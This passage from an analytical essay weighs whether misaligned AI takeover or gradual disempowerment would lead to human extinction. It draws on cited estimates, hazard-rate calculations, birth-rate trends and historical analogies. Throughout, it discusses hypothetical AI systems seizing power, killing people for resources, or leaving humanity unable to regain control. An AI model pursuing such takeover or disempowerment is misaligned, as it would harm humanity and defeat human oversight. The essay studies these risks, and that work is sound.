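Christiano's other main causes are weakness and unusual preferences. A system only slightly stronger than humanity might kill a great many people to be sure of winning. A system with unusual preferences might have a goal that people are in the way of, such as turning the Earth specifically into a giant data centre. He thinks each of these is more likely than Soares's case, in which a system doesn't care about people at all and kills them for their resources.

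### Greenblatt's estimate

Greenblatt weighs considerations like these in a 2025 essay for Redwood Research and estimates a roughly 25 percent chance that everyone dies if misaligned AI systems take over.

| Cause of death | Chance of extinction | Wider death toll |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 15% | 25% chance that a large fraction of people die, including the extinction cases |
| AI systems that want to kill people, or to change them so much that it amounts to killing | 4% | 8% chance of many deaths |
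| The takeover itself | 5% | A quarter of people on average, provided industry doesn't cause extinction |

In the 75 percent of cases where humanity survives, he expects an average of about 35 percent of people to die. Overall expected deaths are therefore 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.35, or about half of everyone alive.

For industrial expansion, Greenblatt starts with an 85 percent chance that the systems have at least a small motivation to keep people alive. He estimates a 20 percent chance that a small motivation isn't enough, for instance because the systems are racing each other. This leaves roughly a 70 percent chance that people are safe from industrial expansion. He then adjusts slightly for the possibility that the systems care a lot about people or don't want to expand quickly.

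Greenblatt's 25 percent estimate falls to about 15 percent without the deaths from takeover and from hostile motives. The 15 percent still includes some violence, because his industrial category covers systems that dismantle the biosphere for materials or kill people who get slightly in their way. His estimate also covers only seizures of power. The 15 percent could be too high for a gradual loss of control, because systems that had gained power through deals they kept might be more inclined to keep later promises.

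A commenter on the essay agrees with much of this reasoning but puts the chance that AI systems would care "even a little bit" at no more than 10 to 15 percent. The table replaces Greenblatt's 85 percent with the commenter's figures and keeps his 20 percent chance that a small motivation isn't enough.

| | Greenblatt (85%) | Commenter, high (15%) | Commenter, low (10%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI systems don't care at all | 15% | 85% | 90% |
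| They care, but not enough to protect people | 17% | 3% | 2% |
| They care enough | 68% | 12% | 8% |

Greenblatt says that powerful AI systems with no motivation to spare people would end up killing everyone. On that basis, the chance of extinction from industry alone would rise to between 85 and 90 percent. But in his figures, two in five of the disasters that kill a large fraction of people leave some survivors. If that ratio held, the chance would be about 55 percent. Including his other two causes, the total could rise from 25 percent to between a little under 60 and about 90 percent.

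### Would AI systems care at all?

MacAskill thinks the requirement for human survival is very easy to meet, since only a tiny fraction of AI systems would need to care a tiny amount about keeping humans alive. In the discussion of Hutchinson's essay, he suggests that they might care about people for their own sake, feel nostalgic about them, or want to honour promises they made to win human allies. They might also want some humans for experiments, which would prevent extinction, though those humans might fare badly. Christiano adds that preferences seem to form messily, and that nobody can point to an intelligent system that would reliably not care at all.

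*Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* (2025) argues that training on human writing might give AI systems about as much concern for us as we would have for a civilization of intelligent octopuses. Most people wouldn't want the octopuses to die out if they could save them safely while giving up almost nothing. A commenter objects that people have treated Indigenous peoples and endangered species badly, so it is unclear why systems trained on human writing would do better.

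Yudkowsky thinks making an AI system care a little about humans is as hard as making it care a lot. In a question-and-answer session with the podcast Bankless, he compares it to writing a computer system that runs Windows 11 only a tiny fraction of the time, since somebody would still have to write all of Windows 11. He and Soares expand on this in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They suspect that people's habit of caring slightly about almost everything they come across is a human quirk, perhaps related to peer pressure, and they don't expect AI systems to share it.

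The Windows comparison works better for a good future than for mere survival. The supplement lists seven ways an AI system might care about people a little, but in the wrong way. It might hold humanity to the values of the 2020s forever, build a world that satisfies people's cruelty as fully as their kindness, steer human development towards its own strange tastes, or keep people apart and grant wishes that ruin most of them. These four outcomes are grim, but they leave humans alive. In the other three, humans might not survive. The system might grant someone's wish for humanity to end, decide that nematodes count as people and build a paradise for them, or keep only digital copies of human minds. Yudkowsky and Soares offer these as illustrations, not forecasts, so the count proves little, but it suggests that many misdirected kinds of caring would still prevent extinction.

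### Would they care about actual humans?

An AI system might care about something close to people and replace us with it. In his answer to Christiano, Soares says it is moderately likely that an AI system would care a tiny bit about something like humans, but he expects it to build an improved copy. He compares this to people who want to preserve nature and also end the suffering of wild animals. If they succeeded, the result might not be much like nature. In *Niceness is unnatural*, he argues that human kindness depends on many details, which a very different mind would probably fill in differently.

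This objection is strong if the system cares about a certain kind of being, because living people are unlikely to be the best possible example of that kind. It is weaker if the system respects beings that already exist. Another commenter on Soares's essay thinks AI systems could easily learn to avoid trampling on others. Such a system would not create humans, but it would leave them alone because they were there first. Most people treat their neighbours this way, without considering whether better people could replace them.

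### Share or amount

Even a system that cared about living people might not care in a way that led it to give up resources for them. According to *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, about 4 billion galaxies are within reach, so a billionth of them is four galaxies. A system that set aside a fixed share of its wealth for people could give up that billionth with little loss. But a system that weighed people against other uses of those resources would need to value them more than four galaxies.

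The commenter who gave the 10 to 15 percent figure imagines a system that values killing one person at −1 and having a star to use at +1,000. It would give up 8 million stars to spare 8 billion people, so the commenter concludes that it would slow down its industry for them. But if a galaxy has 100 billion stars, four galaxies have 50,000 times as many as the system would give up. It would spare people only if doing so took less than about 1 part in 50 trillion of everything within reach, far below Christiano's range. Greenblatt's 85 percent is therefore much easier to defend for systems that care in proportion to their wealth.

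Impatience could have a similar effect. Suppose a system values everything 10 percent less for each year it has to wait. A month's delay would then lose it about 0.8 percent of the value it hopes for, which is roughly 8 million times as much as losing a billionth. Greenblatt points out that such a system would have less reason to attempt a takeover, since the rewards would come later, and more reason to accept a deal with people. He also thinks it possible, though unlikely, that a system would care slightly about people but never help them, just as human organizations often fail to act on very small priorities.

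### Payment from elsewhere

AI systems that didn't care about people might still keep them alive in exchange for something. After a takeover, people would have little to offer. They could demand no more resources than it would take to get rid of them, and a system with effectively all power would need few resources to do that. Any worthwhile offer would probably have to come from another civilization.

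Aliens might one day buy living humans, or stored copies of their minds, from an AI system that had kept them. Soares finds the sale of stored minds plausible. Some aliens may care about humans even if AI systems trained on human writing do not, because there could be a great many alien civilizations and only a few would have to be interested. The commenter on Greenblatt's essay gives this kind of trade a 5 to 10 percent chance of saving people, against 1 percent for preferences that AI systems learn in training. The commenter is unsure whether the aliens would want humans in particular or would accept a trillion other happy beings instead.

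Some researchers also take seriously the idea of acausal trade, a bargain between parties who can never communicate, in which each acts on a prediction of what the other would do. In Christiano's example, a civilization that kept control of its AI could simulate AI systems that wrongly believe they have defeated their creators, and reward the ones that behave kindly. A system that had really taken over couldn't be sure that it wasn't in one of these simulations. If kindness took only a billionth of its resources, it might be kind in case it was in one.

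In *Decision theory does not imply that we get to have nice things*, Soares rejects the idea that reasoning like this would lead an AI system to leave humanity a few stars. The commenter on Greenblatt's essay adds that if very few versions of humanity keep control of their AI, they will have little to bargain with. Nobody knows how many other civilizations exist or what they want, so it is hard to say how much weight these arguments deserve. Greenblatt finds some of them plausible but has called depending on them "totally insane".

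*Epistle to the successor*, addressed to a future superintelligence, also makes a simpler appeal to self-interest. It argues that the system will know much more later and should keep its options open. Sparing the biosphere might take fewer resources than destroying it and restoring it later. But a system could preserve the option of having humans without keeping any alive. A commenter on *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* suggests that a system unwilling to spend many resources on humans could let everyone die and later recreate humanity from genetic data and internet archives. Similarly, a system that expected to sell humans to aliens might store only their brain scans. In both cases, no humans would be alive in the meantime, and perhaps none would ever live again.

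### Few deaths or nearly everyone

Greenblatt's figure of 50 percent dead is an average over possible outcomes, not a prediction that half of humanity will die. Levin, who thinks people would fight back against industry that was destroying their habitat, doubts that any outcome near the middle is likely, because hospitals, armies and power grids keep deaths low until they are overwhelmed, and then deaths rise very quickly. He compares this to airliner accidents, most of which kill nobody. About half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board, and only a few kill roughly a third or a half of the passengers. A commenter on Hutchinson's essay likewise finds a death rate below 5 percent or above 95 percent more plausible than one around 35 percent.

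Levin gives a 63 percent chance that superintelligence kills less than 1 percent of people and an 8 percent chance that it kills between 1 and 99 percent. The remaining 29 percent covers extinction and the survival of a tiny remnant in zoo-like conditions. He also says that a takeover would kill about 89 percent of people on average. These figures are consistent if a takeover has about a 37 percent chance of happening and almost never leaves most people alive. He would then expect few deaths mainly where no takeover succeeds, which is much more pessimistic than Greenblatt's view.

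The airliner comparison explains why deaths might jump from a few to very many, but not why everyone would die, since humanity is scattered rather than gathered in one cabin. Levin also puts extinction and the zoo-like remnant in the same category, so his 29 percent is an upper limit on the probability he gives to extinction.

### The lives of the survivors

*Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* predicts a much better life for survivors than shelters on a ruined planet, which is how they might live if AI systems spared them only grudgingly. Farm animals suffer because farmers profit from the way they keep them, but superintelligent systems would gain nothing from treating people badly. Once these systems had allotted people some matter and energy, making their lives as good as possible would take very few additional resources. MacAskill thinks our species would probably survive past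 2100 even if AI disempowered it, and he expects that people would in most cases be fairly content.

Surviving humans would still have hardly any of the universe and no way to get more. Soares says they might have an asteroid, a place in an alien zoo or, with luck, a star. Even if they were healthy and long-lived, they could never grow to match the systems in charge, because a small amount of matter can support only so much thinking. If the systems never gave power back, this would be permanent disempowerment.

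Keeping humans alive but disempowered might not be a stable arrangement. A commenter on *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* argues that it exists only if the AI systems' concern for people falls within a narrow range. Humanity would die out, quickly or slowly, if the systems valued people slightly less, and the systems would give people a real share of power if they valued them slightly more.

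## Dying out through falling birth rates

Humanity could also die out while machines treated everyone well. Suppose AI systems do the work and people live comfortably, with machines for company. Some people never look for a partner, and others stop at one child. People die of the usual causes, mostly old age, but each generation is smaller than the last until no one is left.

For AI to cause extinction through falling birth rates, it would have to push those rates down further, or at least keep them low. The effect would have to reach every group of people on Earth and last for centuries, with nobody able to reverse it. The first premise is the easiest to believe, because birth rates were falling long before chatbots existed.

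### Births today

A population replaces itself if women have about 2.1 children each on average, or slightly more where many children die young. *The Likelihood of Persistently Low Global Fertility* (Geruso and Spears, 2026) puts the world average at about 5 in 1950 and a little above 2 today. Two-thirds of people live in countries where birth rates are too low to sustain the population without immigration. *Historic Low Fertility Rate in the United States* (Chamie, 2026) reports that the American rate has reached a record low of 1.6.

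Global fertility may have just fallen below the replacement rate. Aris (2026), in *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time*, describes a paper by Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick, who expect the world's population to peak in 2056. A Chinese news report on the same paper, 红星新闻's *新研究：2026年全球生育率或首次跌破更替水平，人口峰值将提前至2056年* (2026), says they estimate the current fertility rate at 2.2 or lower and the peak population at 9 billion. They found a downward trend in fertility in 219 countries and territories, with no clear sign of levelling off in any of them.

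The United Nations expects a later and higher peak of about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s, according to IISD's *Global Population to Peak This Century*. The thirty-year difference, though important for pensions, matters very little for extinction, because dying out through low birth rates would take centuries.

### The case that births will stay low

In an earlier paper, *With a Whimper* (2023), Geruso and Spears follow the UN's projection to 2100 and then assume that every country settles at a birth rate that is already common. At 1.66 births per woman, the American rate in 2020, fewer than 30 billion more people would ever be born. About 120 billion have been born so far, so four-fifths of all human births would already have happened. Births would fall from around 140 million a year to below 10 million by 2445. At 1.8 births per woman, they would reach that level in 2660, and at 1.0, in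 2270.

Geruso and Spears's main evidence is that low birth rates have not recovered. In 27 countries with good records, women born in at least one year since 1950 averaged fewer than 1.9 children over their lives. The average for women born later has not risen above 2 in any of these countries. Geruso and Spears see no force that would raise it again, because each couple controls only the size of its own family.

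Governments have tried policies to raise birth rates, with little success. In their 2026 paper, Geruso and Spears argue that such policies can greatly change the number of births in a year while having little effect on how many children women have in total. A cash bonus might persuade couples to have their only child at 29 instead of 32, which produces a small baby boom and then a dip.

This is good evidence about the next few decades but much weaker about the next few centuries. The records cover women born since 1950 who have finished having children, little more than one generation. The 27 countries also have similar economies and influence one another, so they are not 27 independent tests. In *If something can’t go on forever, it will stop*, a review of Geruso and Spears's later book, Quiggin (2025) points out that the population reaches zero only if births stay below replacement indefinitely.

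Geruso and Spears don't expect the decline to continue down to the last couple either. They worry that a smaller humanity would be easier to destroy. If deflecting an asteroid costs the same however many people are in danger, 10 billion people could raise more money with a 0.1 percent tax than 10 million equally rich people could with a 50 percent tax. AI would change this argument, because machines could build the rockets. The survivors' safety would then depend less on how many of them there were than on whether the machines would protect them.

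### What AI companions have been shown to do

Estimates of how many people have romantic relationships with AI vary widely depending on the question asked. The Australian university UTS (2026) cites a survey in which 28 percent of Americans reported an intimate or romantic relationship with AI. Utah Policy's *Secret Soulmates* cites a Gallup finding that 10 percent of people aged 18 to 28 interact with an AI girlfriend or boyfriend at least monthly. Axios' *AI companions are filling the human connection gaps* (2026) reports that under 10 percent of people aged 25 to 34, the highest share of any age group, said they felt an emotional bond with an AI system.

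The Institute for Family Studies' *Study Reveals AI Romantic Companions Impact on Young Adults' Relationships* (2026) describes a survey of Americans aged 18 to 30 who had a partner. Fifteen percent regularly used AI romantic companions, and frequent users had less stable relationships. The companions may have damaged those relationships, but people in unhappy relationships may also be more likely to use them.

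Interviews suggest that the effect differs from person to person. In *The AI Amplifier Effect* (2026), one participant got on better with a human partner after using AI to relieve stress, while another preferred AI to real friends because it required less effort. *My Boyfriend is AI* (2025) analysed 1,506 posts from a Reddit community and found that only 1.1 percent explicitly described replacing human relationships with AI. But most of the posts came from people who were single or didn't mention a partner. A study like this can't identify people who would have married if they hadn't used a chatbot.

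None of these studies measured births, so the claim that AI companions reduce them is still conjecture. The Institute for Family Studies' *What Will Artificial Intelligence Do to Birthrates* says it is hard to imagine any effect that isn't negative, though it also mentions a social media claim that ChatGPT is making young women keener on having children. To measure the effect of companions, researchers would have to follow similar people with and without them for at least ten years and count their children.

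The Chinese government has begun to regulate chatbot romances before their effect on birth rates is known. China's population has fallen for four years in a row, and annual births have nearly halved since 2016. New rules that took effect in July 2026 forbid chatbots to encourage emotional dependence or to form virtual romances with minors. Alibaba and ByteDance have already disabled some features, according to *China targets chatbot romances as population crisis deepens* (2026). The rules may not raise births at all, but they show that at least one powerful government is willing to intervene.

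AI could give governments less reason to worry about low birth rates. They worry largely because fewer workers have to support more pensioners, which would matter less if machines did the work. A state that paid everyone an income might even prefer fewer children, as Duvenaud expects.

### How long it would take

Each generation is the size of the last one multiplied by the number of births per woman divided by 2.1. At 1.05 births, for example, every generation is half as large as its parents'. After 23 generations, 8.2 billion people would have become about 1,000:

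8.2 × 10⁹ × (1.05 / 2.1)²³ ≈ 1,000

The table assumes 30 years per generation and the same birth rate everywhere. It leaves out the next few decades, when the population will keep growing because so many people are young.

| Births per woman | Size of each generation relative to the last | Generations until 1,000 people remain | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 (South America today) | 86% | 103 | 3,100 |
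| 1.6 (United States) | 76% | 59 | 1,760 |
| 1.2 (East Asia) | 57% | 28 | 850 |
| 1.05 | 50% | 23 | 690 |
| 0.7 | 33% | 14 or 15 | 435 |

A population of 1,000 is small enough that inbreeding or a run of bad luck might wipe it out. Even the lowest rates in the table are plausible, since Singapore's was 0.87 in 2025, according to the Russian agency АПН's *Рождаемость в мире впервые упала ниже уровня воспроизводства населения* (2026). But 690 years is slightly longer than the time since the Black Death, and hardly any custom from that period has survived unchanged everywhere.

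### Groups with large families

The outcome changes if one group keeps having more children. Suppose that among the 8.2 billion there are a million people who average 4.2 births per woman, and that their descendants do the same. Their numbers double every generation and pass one billion after ten generations, or 300 years. By then everyone else, at 1.05 births per woman, has shrunk to 8 million. The world's population falls to about 190 million after six or seven generations and then grows again.

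The Amish and Israel's ultra-Orthodox Jews, or Haredim, are groups like this. Elizabethtown College's *Amish Population Profile 2026* (2026) estimates that North America has 421,200 Amish and that their number doubles about every 20 years. Amish families have five or more children on average, and at least 85 percent of the children join the church as young adults. The Haredim number about 1.26 million and have about six children per woman.

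Arenberg, Kuruc and colleagues (2022), in *Research Note*, a paper that Geruso and Spears co-wrote, argue that such groups don't guarantee a recovery. If each woman in the group has F daughters, and a share p of them keep to large families, then the group shrinks whenever

p × F < 1

provided nobody joins from outside. Five children means about 2.4 daughters, so the Amish figure is roughly 0.85 × 2.4, or 2. Amish numbers would fall only if fewer than about 41 percent of the children stayed.

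Arenberg and colleagues give an example in which women in a high-fertility group have an average of 1.2 daughters and other women have 0.33. Eighty percent of the first group's children stay in the high-fertility group, and a quarter of the other women's children join it. The population still declines, but eventually by only about 1.3 percent per generation. At that rate, a population of 8.2 billion would take about 36,000 years to fall to 1,000.

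They also object that large families are getting smaller. Births have fallen in all but two of the 48 mostly developing countries they examined. In the United States, both religious and non-religious women born in the 1970s had about 20 percent fewer children than those born in the 1940s. The Taub Center's *Israel 2025* (2025) projects that births will decline to 4.3 per woman among Haredim and 2.3 among other religious Jewish women. Israel had more Jewish births in early 2026 than a year before, but total births can rise even as each woman has fewer children, if there are more women of childbearing age.

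These objections are good reasons to doubt that the Amish will restore the world's population to 8 billion, but weaker reasons to expect extinction. Geruso and Spears ask how a close-knit group would keep its customs once it had hundreds of millions of members, but the group wouldn't need to grow for the species to survive. It could average 2.1 children per woman and stay at 421,200.

### What could defeat the rebound

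AI would therefore have to change every such group, including those that avoid modern technology. The American Spectator's *Amish Population Surpasses 400,000* cites a study of people who speak Pennsylvania Dutch, the language of most Amish. Those who lived on farms and had no phones showed no sign of limiting how many children they had. Because such families don't talk to chatbots, AI would have to influence them mainly by drawing their children away. It might succeed if life outside offered a good income without work and an AI companion that was always available and patient.

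But temptation would also leave behind the people who were best at resisting it. If half the children left one village and only a tenth left another, the second village's way of life would spread to new settlements while the first village died out. The temptation would have to get stronger with each generation to overcome the beliefs and habits that had protected the people who remained. That is easier to imagine if an AI system was trying to end the species. Such a system could aim at extinction without killing anyone, which isn't possible on the other routes.

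The other danger is losing land. The Amish often start new settlements to get fertile land at reasonable prices, and a machine economy might raise those prices beyond what they can afford. At first this would probably only stop them from expanding. They would die out only if they also lost the farms they already had, or if crowding pushed births below replacement and kept them there.

### Artificial wombs and longer lives

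Technology could also make it easier to have children. Geruso and Spears mention artificial wombs and robot nannies, though they doubt anyone should count on having them within 300 years. Their doubt seems too cautious if AI does most research.

Although artificial wombs would not make anyone want a child, they could let a few people who want many children make up for everyone else. If nine women in ten had no children, the tenth would need to have 21 to keep the population steady. This is practically impossible today, but a community with artificial wombs and automated childcare might manage it. A government or charity could also raise children without waiting for couples to volunteer.

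Longer lives would help only to a limited extent if people still aged and had children at the same times of life. Each generation would still be half the size of the last, though more generations would be alive at once. Abolishing ageing would help much more. If people had no children but faced only a 1 in 2,000 chance of dying each year, a population of 8.2 billion would take about 32,000 years to fall to 1,000, which would leave plenty of time for people to decide to have children again.

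### Whether a chosen end would be a failure

If people freely chose to die out, Greenblatt would not count it as extinction by AI, but it could still be an outcome that hardly anyone wanted. Geruso and Spears describe the number of future people as an externality, an effect on others that the person deciding has no reason to consider. A couple might want humanity to continue and still stop at one child, because a second would make no noticeable difference to the species.

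Whether dying out this way would be a failure of AI depends on whether people could still act together. If they understood what would happen and could have shifted money and time towards parents, but decided against it, even those who thought the outcome a terrible loss would find it hard to call it a failure of AI. If AI systems controlled the budget and nobody could change it, the decline would partly be a result of disempowerment.

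Extinction would also require nearly everyone to choose small families. A single community of a few thousand people who wanted children and could raise them would be enough to keep the species going. Most people might plausibly choose small families freely for a century or two, but it is much harder to believe that every culture on Earth would do so for 23 generations without AI systems having shaped what people wanted.

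## Whether lasting disempowerment ends in extinction

Heat, hunger or falling birth rates could end the species only by reaching everyone, and each could easily miss some people. A more general argument is that if people can no longer protect themselves, something will eventually destroy them, because even if they survive one threat, others will follow.

The Existential Risk Observatory uses a version of this argument in its reply to the RAND study of how AI might kill everyone. It points out that an AI system in control would have billions of years to carry out any plan, so if one attempt missed a few island villages, it could try something else a century later. That is a good answer to the objection that humanity is too scattered to kill. But the Observatory adds that extinction would follow "if desired", and in a non-violent failure nobody desires it. People would then have to die through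 accident, neglect or a change in the systems' goals.

Mowshowitz thinks people are unlikely to survive gradual disempowerment for long. He distinguishes the moment when everybody dies from the point at which humanity can no longer avoid it, which he calls "drawing dead", after the poker term for holding a hand that no further card can save. People could still have plenty of resources at that point and live for some time afterwards.

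The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a review of the evidence by a large group of experts, notes that researchers have described the paths from lost control to catastrophe only "in broad strokes". It adds that computer viruses have long spread almost irreversibly without collapsing the internet. This comparison is only mildly reassuring, because people still run the internet and can repair what viruses damage.

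### Survival at different hazard rates

The hazard rate is the chance that something destroys a population in a given year, if it has survived until then. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, use a standard formula for the chance of surviving to year t:

S(t) = e^(−H(t))

Here H(t) is the sum of the yearly hazard rates up to year t. A population has a chance of surviving indefinitely only if this sum never exceeds some fixed limit.

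Suppose, for illustration, that disempowered people initially face a 0.1 percent annual risk of extinction. Their long-term prospects depend on how that risk changes.

| How the hazard changes | Alive after 1,000 years | After 10,000 years | After 1 million years | Indefinitely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at 0.1% | 37% | Under 0.01% | Almost 0 | 0 |
| Falls to a half of that after 100 years, a third after 200, a quarter after 300, and so on | 79% | 63% | 40% | 0 |
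| Halves every century until it reaches one in a million, then stays there | 87% | 86% | 32% | 0 |
| Halves every century forever | 87% | 87% | 87% | 87% |

Losing control therefore makes extinction certain only if the hazard doesn't fall fast enough. Even then, extinction may take a very long time. If the hazard falls to a half, a third, a quarter and so on of its starting level, extinction is eventually certain, but humanity still has a 20 percent chance of surviving for a billion years.

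The same calculation applies to people who govern themselves. *What is existential security* explains that lasting safety, in Ord's sense, requires the yearly risk to keep falling or to stay extremely low. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite an estimate that puts the yearly existential risk from natural disasters below 1 in 870,000, so almost all of a 0.1 percent hazard would have to come from people or machines. AI systems in control might remove some of that hazard, for instance by preventing nuclear war. To blame extinction on disempowerment, we would need reason to think that people without power face a higher hazard than people with it, or one that falls more slowly.

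Trammell and Aschenbrenner give one such reason, though they were writing about a humanity that makes its own choices. As people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and staying alive matters more, so they spend more on safety. If this effect is strong enough, the hazard first rises with dangerous technology and later falls towards zero. But the people who pay for safety in this model are also the people at risk. Rich AI systems would have a similar reason to protect themselves, but would protect humans only as far as they cared about humans.

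### What could keep the hazard high

AI systems might stop caring about people as new systems replace old ones. *Survivorship curves and existential risk*, by Anders Sandberg, distinguishes a continuing hazard from a transition risk, which people face once, when something changes. The risk from repeated transitions accumulates. If new AI systems replace old ones every ten years, and each replacement has a 1 percent chance of producing systems that let humanity die, people have a 37 percent chance of surviving 1,000 years, the same as with a constant hazard of 0.1 percent a year.

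Competition could also change the systems' goals. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, the economist Robin Hanson points out that values could stop changing either because an immortal ruler enforces them or because competition selects whichever values spread best. Under competition, systems that protected people would have to keep up with those that didn't. If protection made them grow 1 percent more slowly, they would be half the size of their rivals after 100 doublings. If it slowed them by only a billionth, falling that far behind would take a billion doublings, and resources would run out long before then. Competition would therefore threaten people mainly where protecting them slowed growth substantially, as it might during a race to industrialize the Earth.

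Even rare wars between AI systems could eventually lead to human extinction, though that extinction would be violent. If a war occurred every thousand years and each had a 10 percent chance of killing everyone, humanity would have about a 35 percent chance of surviving for 10,000 years.

People might also lose their habitat so slowly that no single loss seems fatal. If machines took 1 percent of people's remaining land every decade, people would still have 37 percent of their original land after 1,000 years. After 10,000 years they would have an area about the size of Brunei, where a single crop disease could threaten everyone.

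Losing bargaining power makes each of these dangers harder for people to resist. But once nobody needs their work, they have no bargaining power left to lose, so the hazard might rise sharply at first and then level off. The loss of bargaining power therefore doesn't explain why the hazard would keep rising.

### What could bring it down

*Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay by MacAskill for the research group Forethought, describes how a government could make rules last. It could build an AI system whose goal was to enforce a constitution, and keep copies in several places. From time to time, it could reload the original version and ask whether the current one still followed the constitution. Rival powers could enforce a treaty in the same way. If the rules protected people, handovers between AI systems would become much less dangerous. Upheavals from new technology would also end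 once nothing important was left to invent.

Short-lived rules might give people time to make better ones. MacAskill imagines rulers who can very probably stay in power for ten years, use that time to secure another 20, then another 40, and so on. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". A protector of humanity could secure its position in the same way. But longer periods alone don't make power permanent. If the chance of losing power is 10 percent in every period, the rulers have a 35 percent chance of lasting ten periods, or more than 10,000 years, but they are certain to fall eventually. If the chance instead halves each period, starting at 10 percent, they have about an 81 percent chance of ruling forever.

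Whether any society could be this stable is uncertain. A proponent of the idea that AI could make societies stable for billions of years concedes in *Weak point in “most important century”* that his main discussion of it is "pretty hand-wavy".

Settlement beyond Earth could reduce the risk of extinction because a local disaster would no longer reach everyone. A commenter on *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* argues that extinction should get much less likely as the number of independent groups grows. But, as with scattered survivors on Earth, settlements would lose this protection if one cause could affect them all. If the same AI systems supplied air to every settlement, a change in those systems' goals could kill everyone. Disempowered people might also need permission to leave Earth.

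Settlers might be safer if they could defend their new home. Forethought's essay suggests that star systems may be much easier to defend than to conquer, so whoever first settled one could hold it indefinitely. People who held a single star system would no longer depend on anyone's goodwill, even if they had no influence elsewhere. But they would have to reach a star system before somebody else claimed it, which would be difficult if they had already lost control of industry.

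People on Earth might have to rely on protectors whose goals don't change. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* argues that if AI systems can prevent unwanted changes in their own values and those of their descendants, even a slight concern for humanity could last indefinitely. Having such protectors early would improve people's chances. If they immediately halve a 0.1 percent annual risk of extinction, people have a 61 percent chance of surviving 1,000 years, compared with 47 percent if they halve it only after 500 years.

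### How one loss leads to the next

The hazard could also rise if people become less able to respond to it. *Disempowerment spirals* (Cotton-Barratt and Douglas, 2025) examines threats that weaken their victims' ability to fight back. A criminal gang can take over a city without defeating the police in battle. It frightens a few witnesses, so prosecutors lose cases, and more witnesses then keep quiet, which makes the next case harder to win.

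Cotton-Barratt and Douglas divide the ability to respond into three parts: noticing a problem and working out what to do, having the means to do it, and getting people to act together. AI could weaken all three. People who rely on AI for news might not learn that their water is getting worse. Even if they did, they might have no engineers to fix it, or might not trust each other enough to pay for the work.

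A spiral can also make people more vulnerable to unrelated dangers. HIV destroys the immune system, but patients usually die of infections that a healthy person would survive. Similarly, a disempowered humanity might die from a drought or an epidemic that earlier generations could have managed. If the annual risk of extinction started at 0.1 percent and doubled every century, humanity would have about a 50 percent chance of surviving 250 years and a 1 percent chance of surviving 500.

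But spirals often stop. Cotton-Barratt and Douglas write that "not all spirals end with the death of the host system", and that one spiral can have several points of no return. A pandemic might become impossible to contain but never threaten to kill everyone. With AI, the process might stop once the systems had all the control they could use. People would then be unable to recover by their own efforts, but their position would stop getting worse. Cotton-Barratt and Douglas admit that they have no tight argument that most existential risks work like this. Their account explains well how people could lose control, but something else would have to cause the later deaths.

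### Extinction or recovery

Over thousands of years, people might also regain their influence. *Until the stars burn out* points out that if a locked-in state has some chance of ending in each period, it may not last for most of the future. If people face a constant yearly extinction hazard h and have a constant yearly chance r of regaining influence, the chance that they regain it before they die out is:

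r / (r + h)

If disempowered people faced a yearly extinction risk of 0.1 percent and had a 1 percent yearly chance of regaining influence, they would have a 91 percent chance of recovering before they died out. With a 0.01 percent yearly chance of recovery, that figure would fall to 9 percent. These figures slightly overstate the chance of lasting recovery, because people who regained influence could lose it again, while extinction is permanent.

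If disempowerment is permanent, r is zero by definition. Then something must be keeping people out of power, such as rules that never change or AI systems whose goals never drift. Those conditions would also remove some of the main dangers to people's lives. Disempowerment therefore leads to extinction most easily in a world that is stable enough to keep people from ever regaining influence but still changes enough that something eventually kills them.

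AI systems could overthrow one another for thousands of years without any of them handing power back to people, and each new regime might be less interested in keeping people alive. Chimpanzees have likewise lived under many human governments, and no revolution has ever put them in charge. Still, this scenario requires both that power keeps changing hands among AI systems and that people never regain it, which is more than "sooner or later" suggests.

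### What people would need to regain influence

Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish how much influence people have today from whether they could get more. A population that decides almost nothing but still has its own schools, farms and councils has better prospects of gaining influence than one that votes but can't replace the systems governing it.

To recover, people would need to understand what the AI systems were doing and know how to run essential services without them. At the same time, they would need food, energy and tools that the systems couldn't cut off. They would also have to be able to meet, agree on a plan and trust that their messages were genuine. The systems would have to allow the attempt or be unable to stop it.

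Dependence makes the first two much harder. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) warns that people may eventually be unable to separate essential infrastructure and markets from AI without risking a collapse. They might then have the legal right to switch the systems off but be unable to survive doing so. A country could test this by running one region's hospitals, power and food supply without AI for a month. If the region couldn't manage, the country could train more people and try again while AI systems still allowed it.

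Freedom from interference is the hardest of these to obtain. People can relearn engineering from books and rebuild an organization over a generation, as they might after a collapse that also stopped the machines. But knowledge and organization won't help them regain control if a far more capable system stops every attempt. Whether disempowerment is permanent may therefore depend mostly on the systems' goals and their continued ability to enforce them.

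### A colony and a reserve

India is an encouraging precedent. It regained self-rule in 1947, after the British had dominated much of it for almost two centuries, although a well-informed observer in 1850 could easily have judged the loss permanent. Indians staffed the railways, courts and most of the army, so they had much of the knowledge they needed to run a state. They had also built a national political movement over more than 60 years. Britain came out of the Second World War exhausted and owing India more than £1 billion, and in 1946 thousands of Indian sailors mutinied. By then Britain could hardly have kept control without sacrifices its voters would have rejected.

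Much of this would be missing under AI rule. Britain needed Indian soldiers and clerks, whereas advanced AI systems might not need people at all. British officials also grew old, and younger politicians with different opinions replaced them. An AI system could keep the same goals as long as its hardware could be replaced. And not every colonized people survived to regain self-rule. The Beothuk of Newfoundland lost access to the coast where they fished as European settlers moved in. Hunger, disease and violence destroyed them, and the last known Beothuk died in 1829.

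A species can survive in a reserve without any prospect of self-rule. Kings and tsars protected the European bison of Białowieża Forest for centuries because they liked to hunt them, and in 1914 the forest held more than 700. When the First World War reached the forest, the protectors lost control, and by 1921 soldiers and poachers had killed every bison there. The species survived because zoos and private parks elsewhere had kept about 50. Its survival had come to depend on people elsewhere wanting bison, because the forest herd was safe only while a regime wanted it and could keep order.

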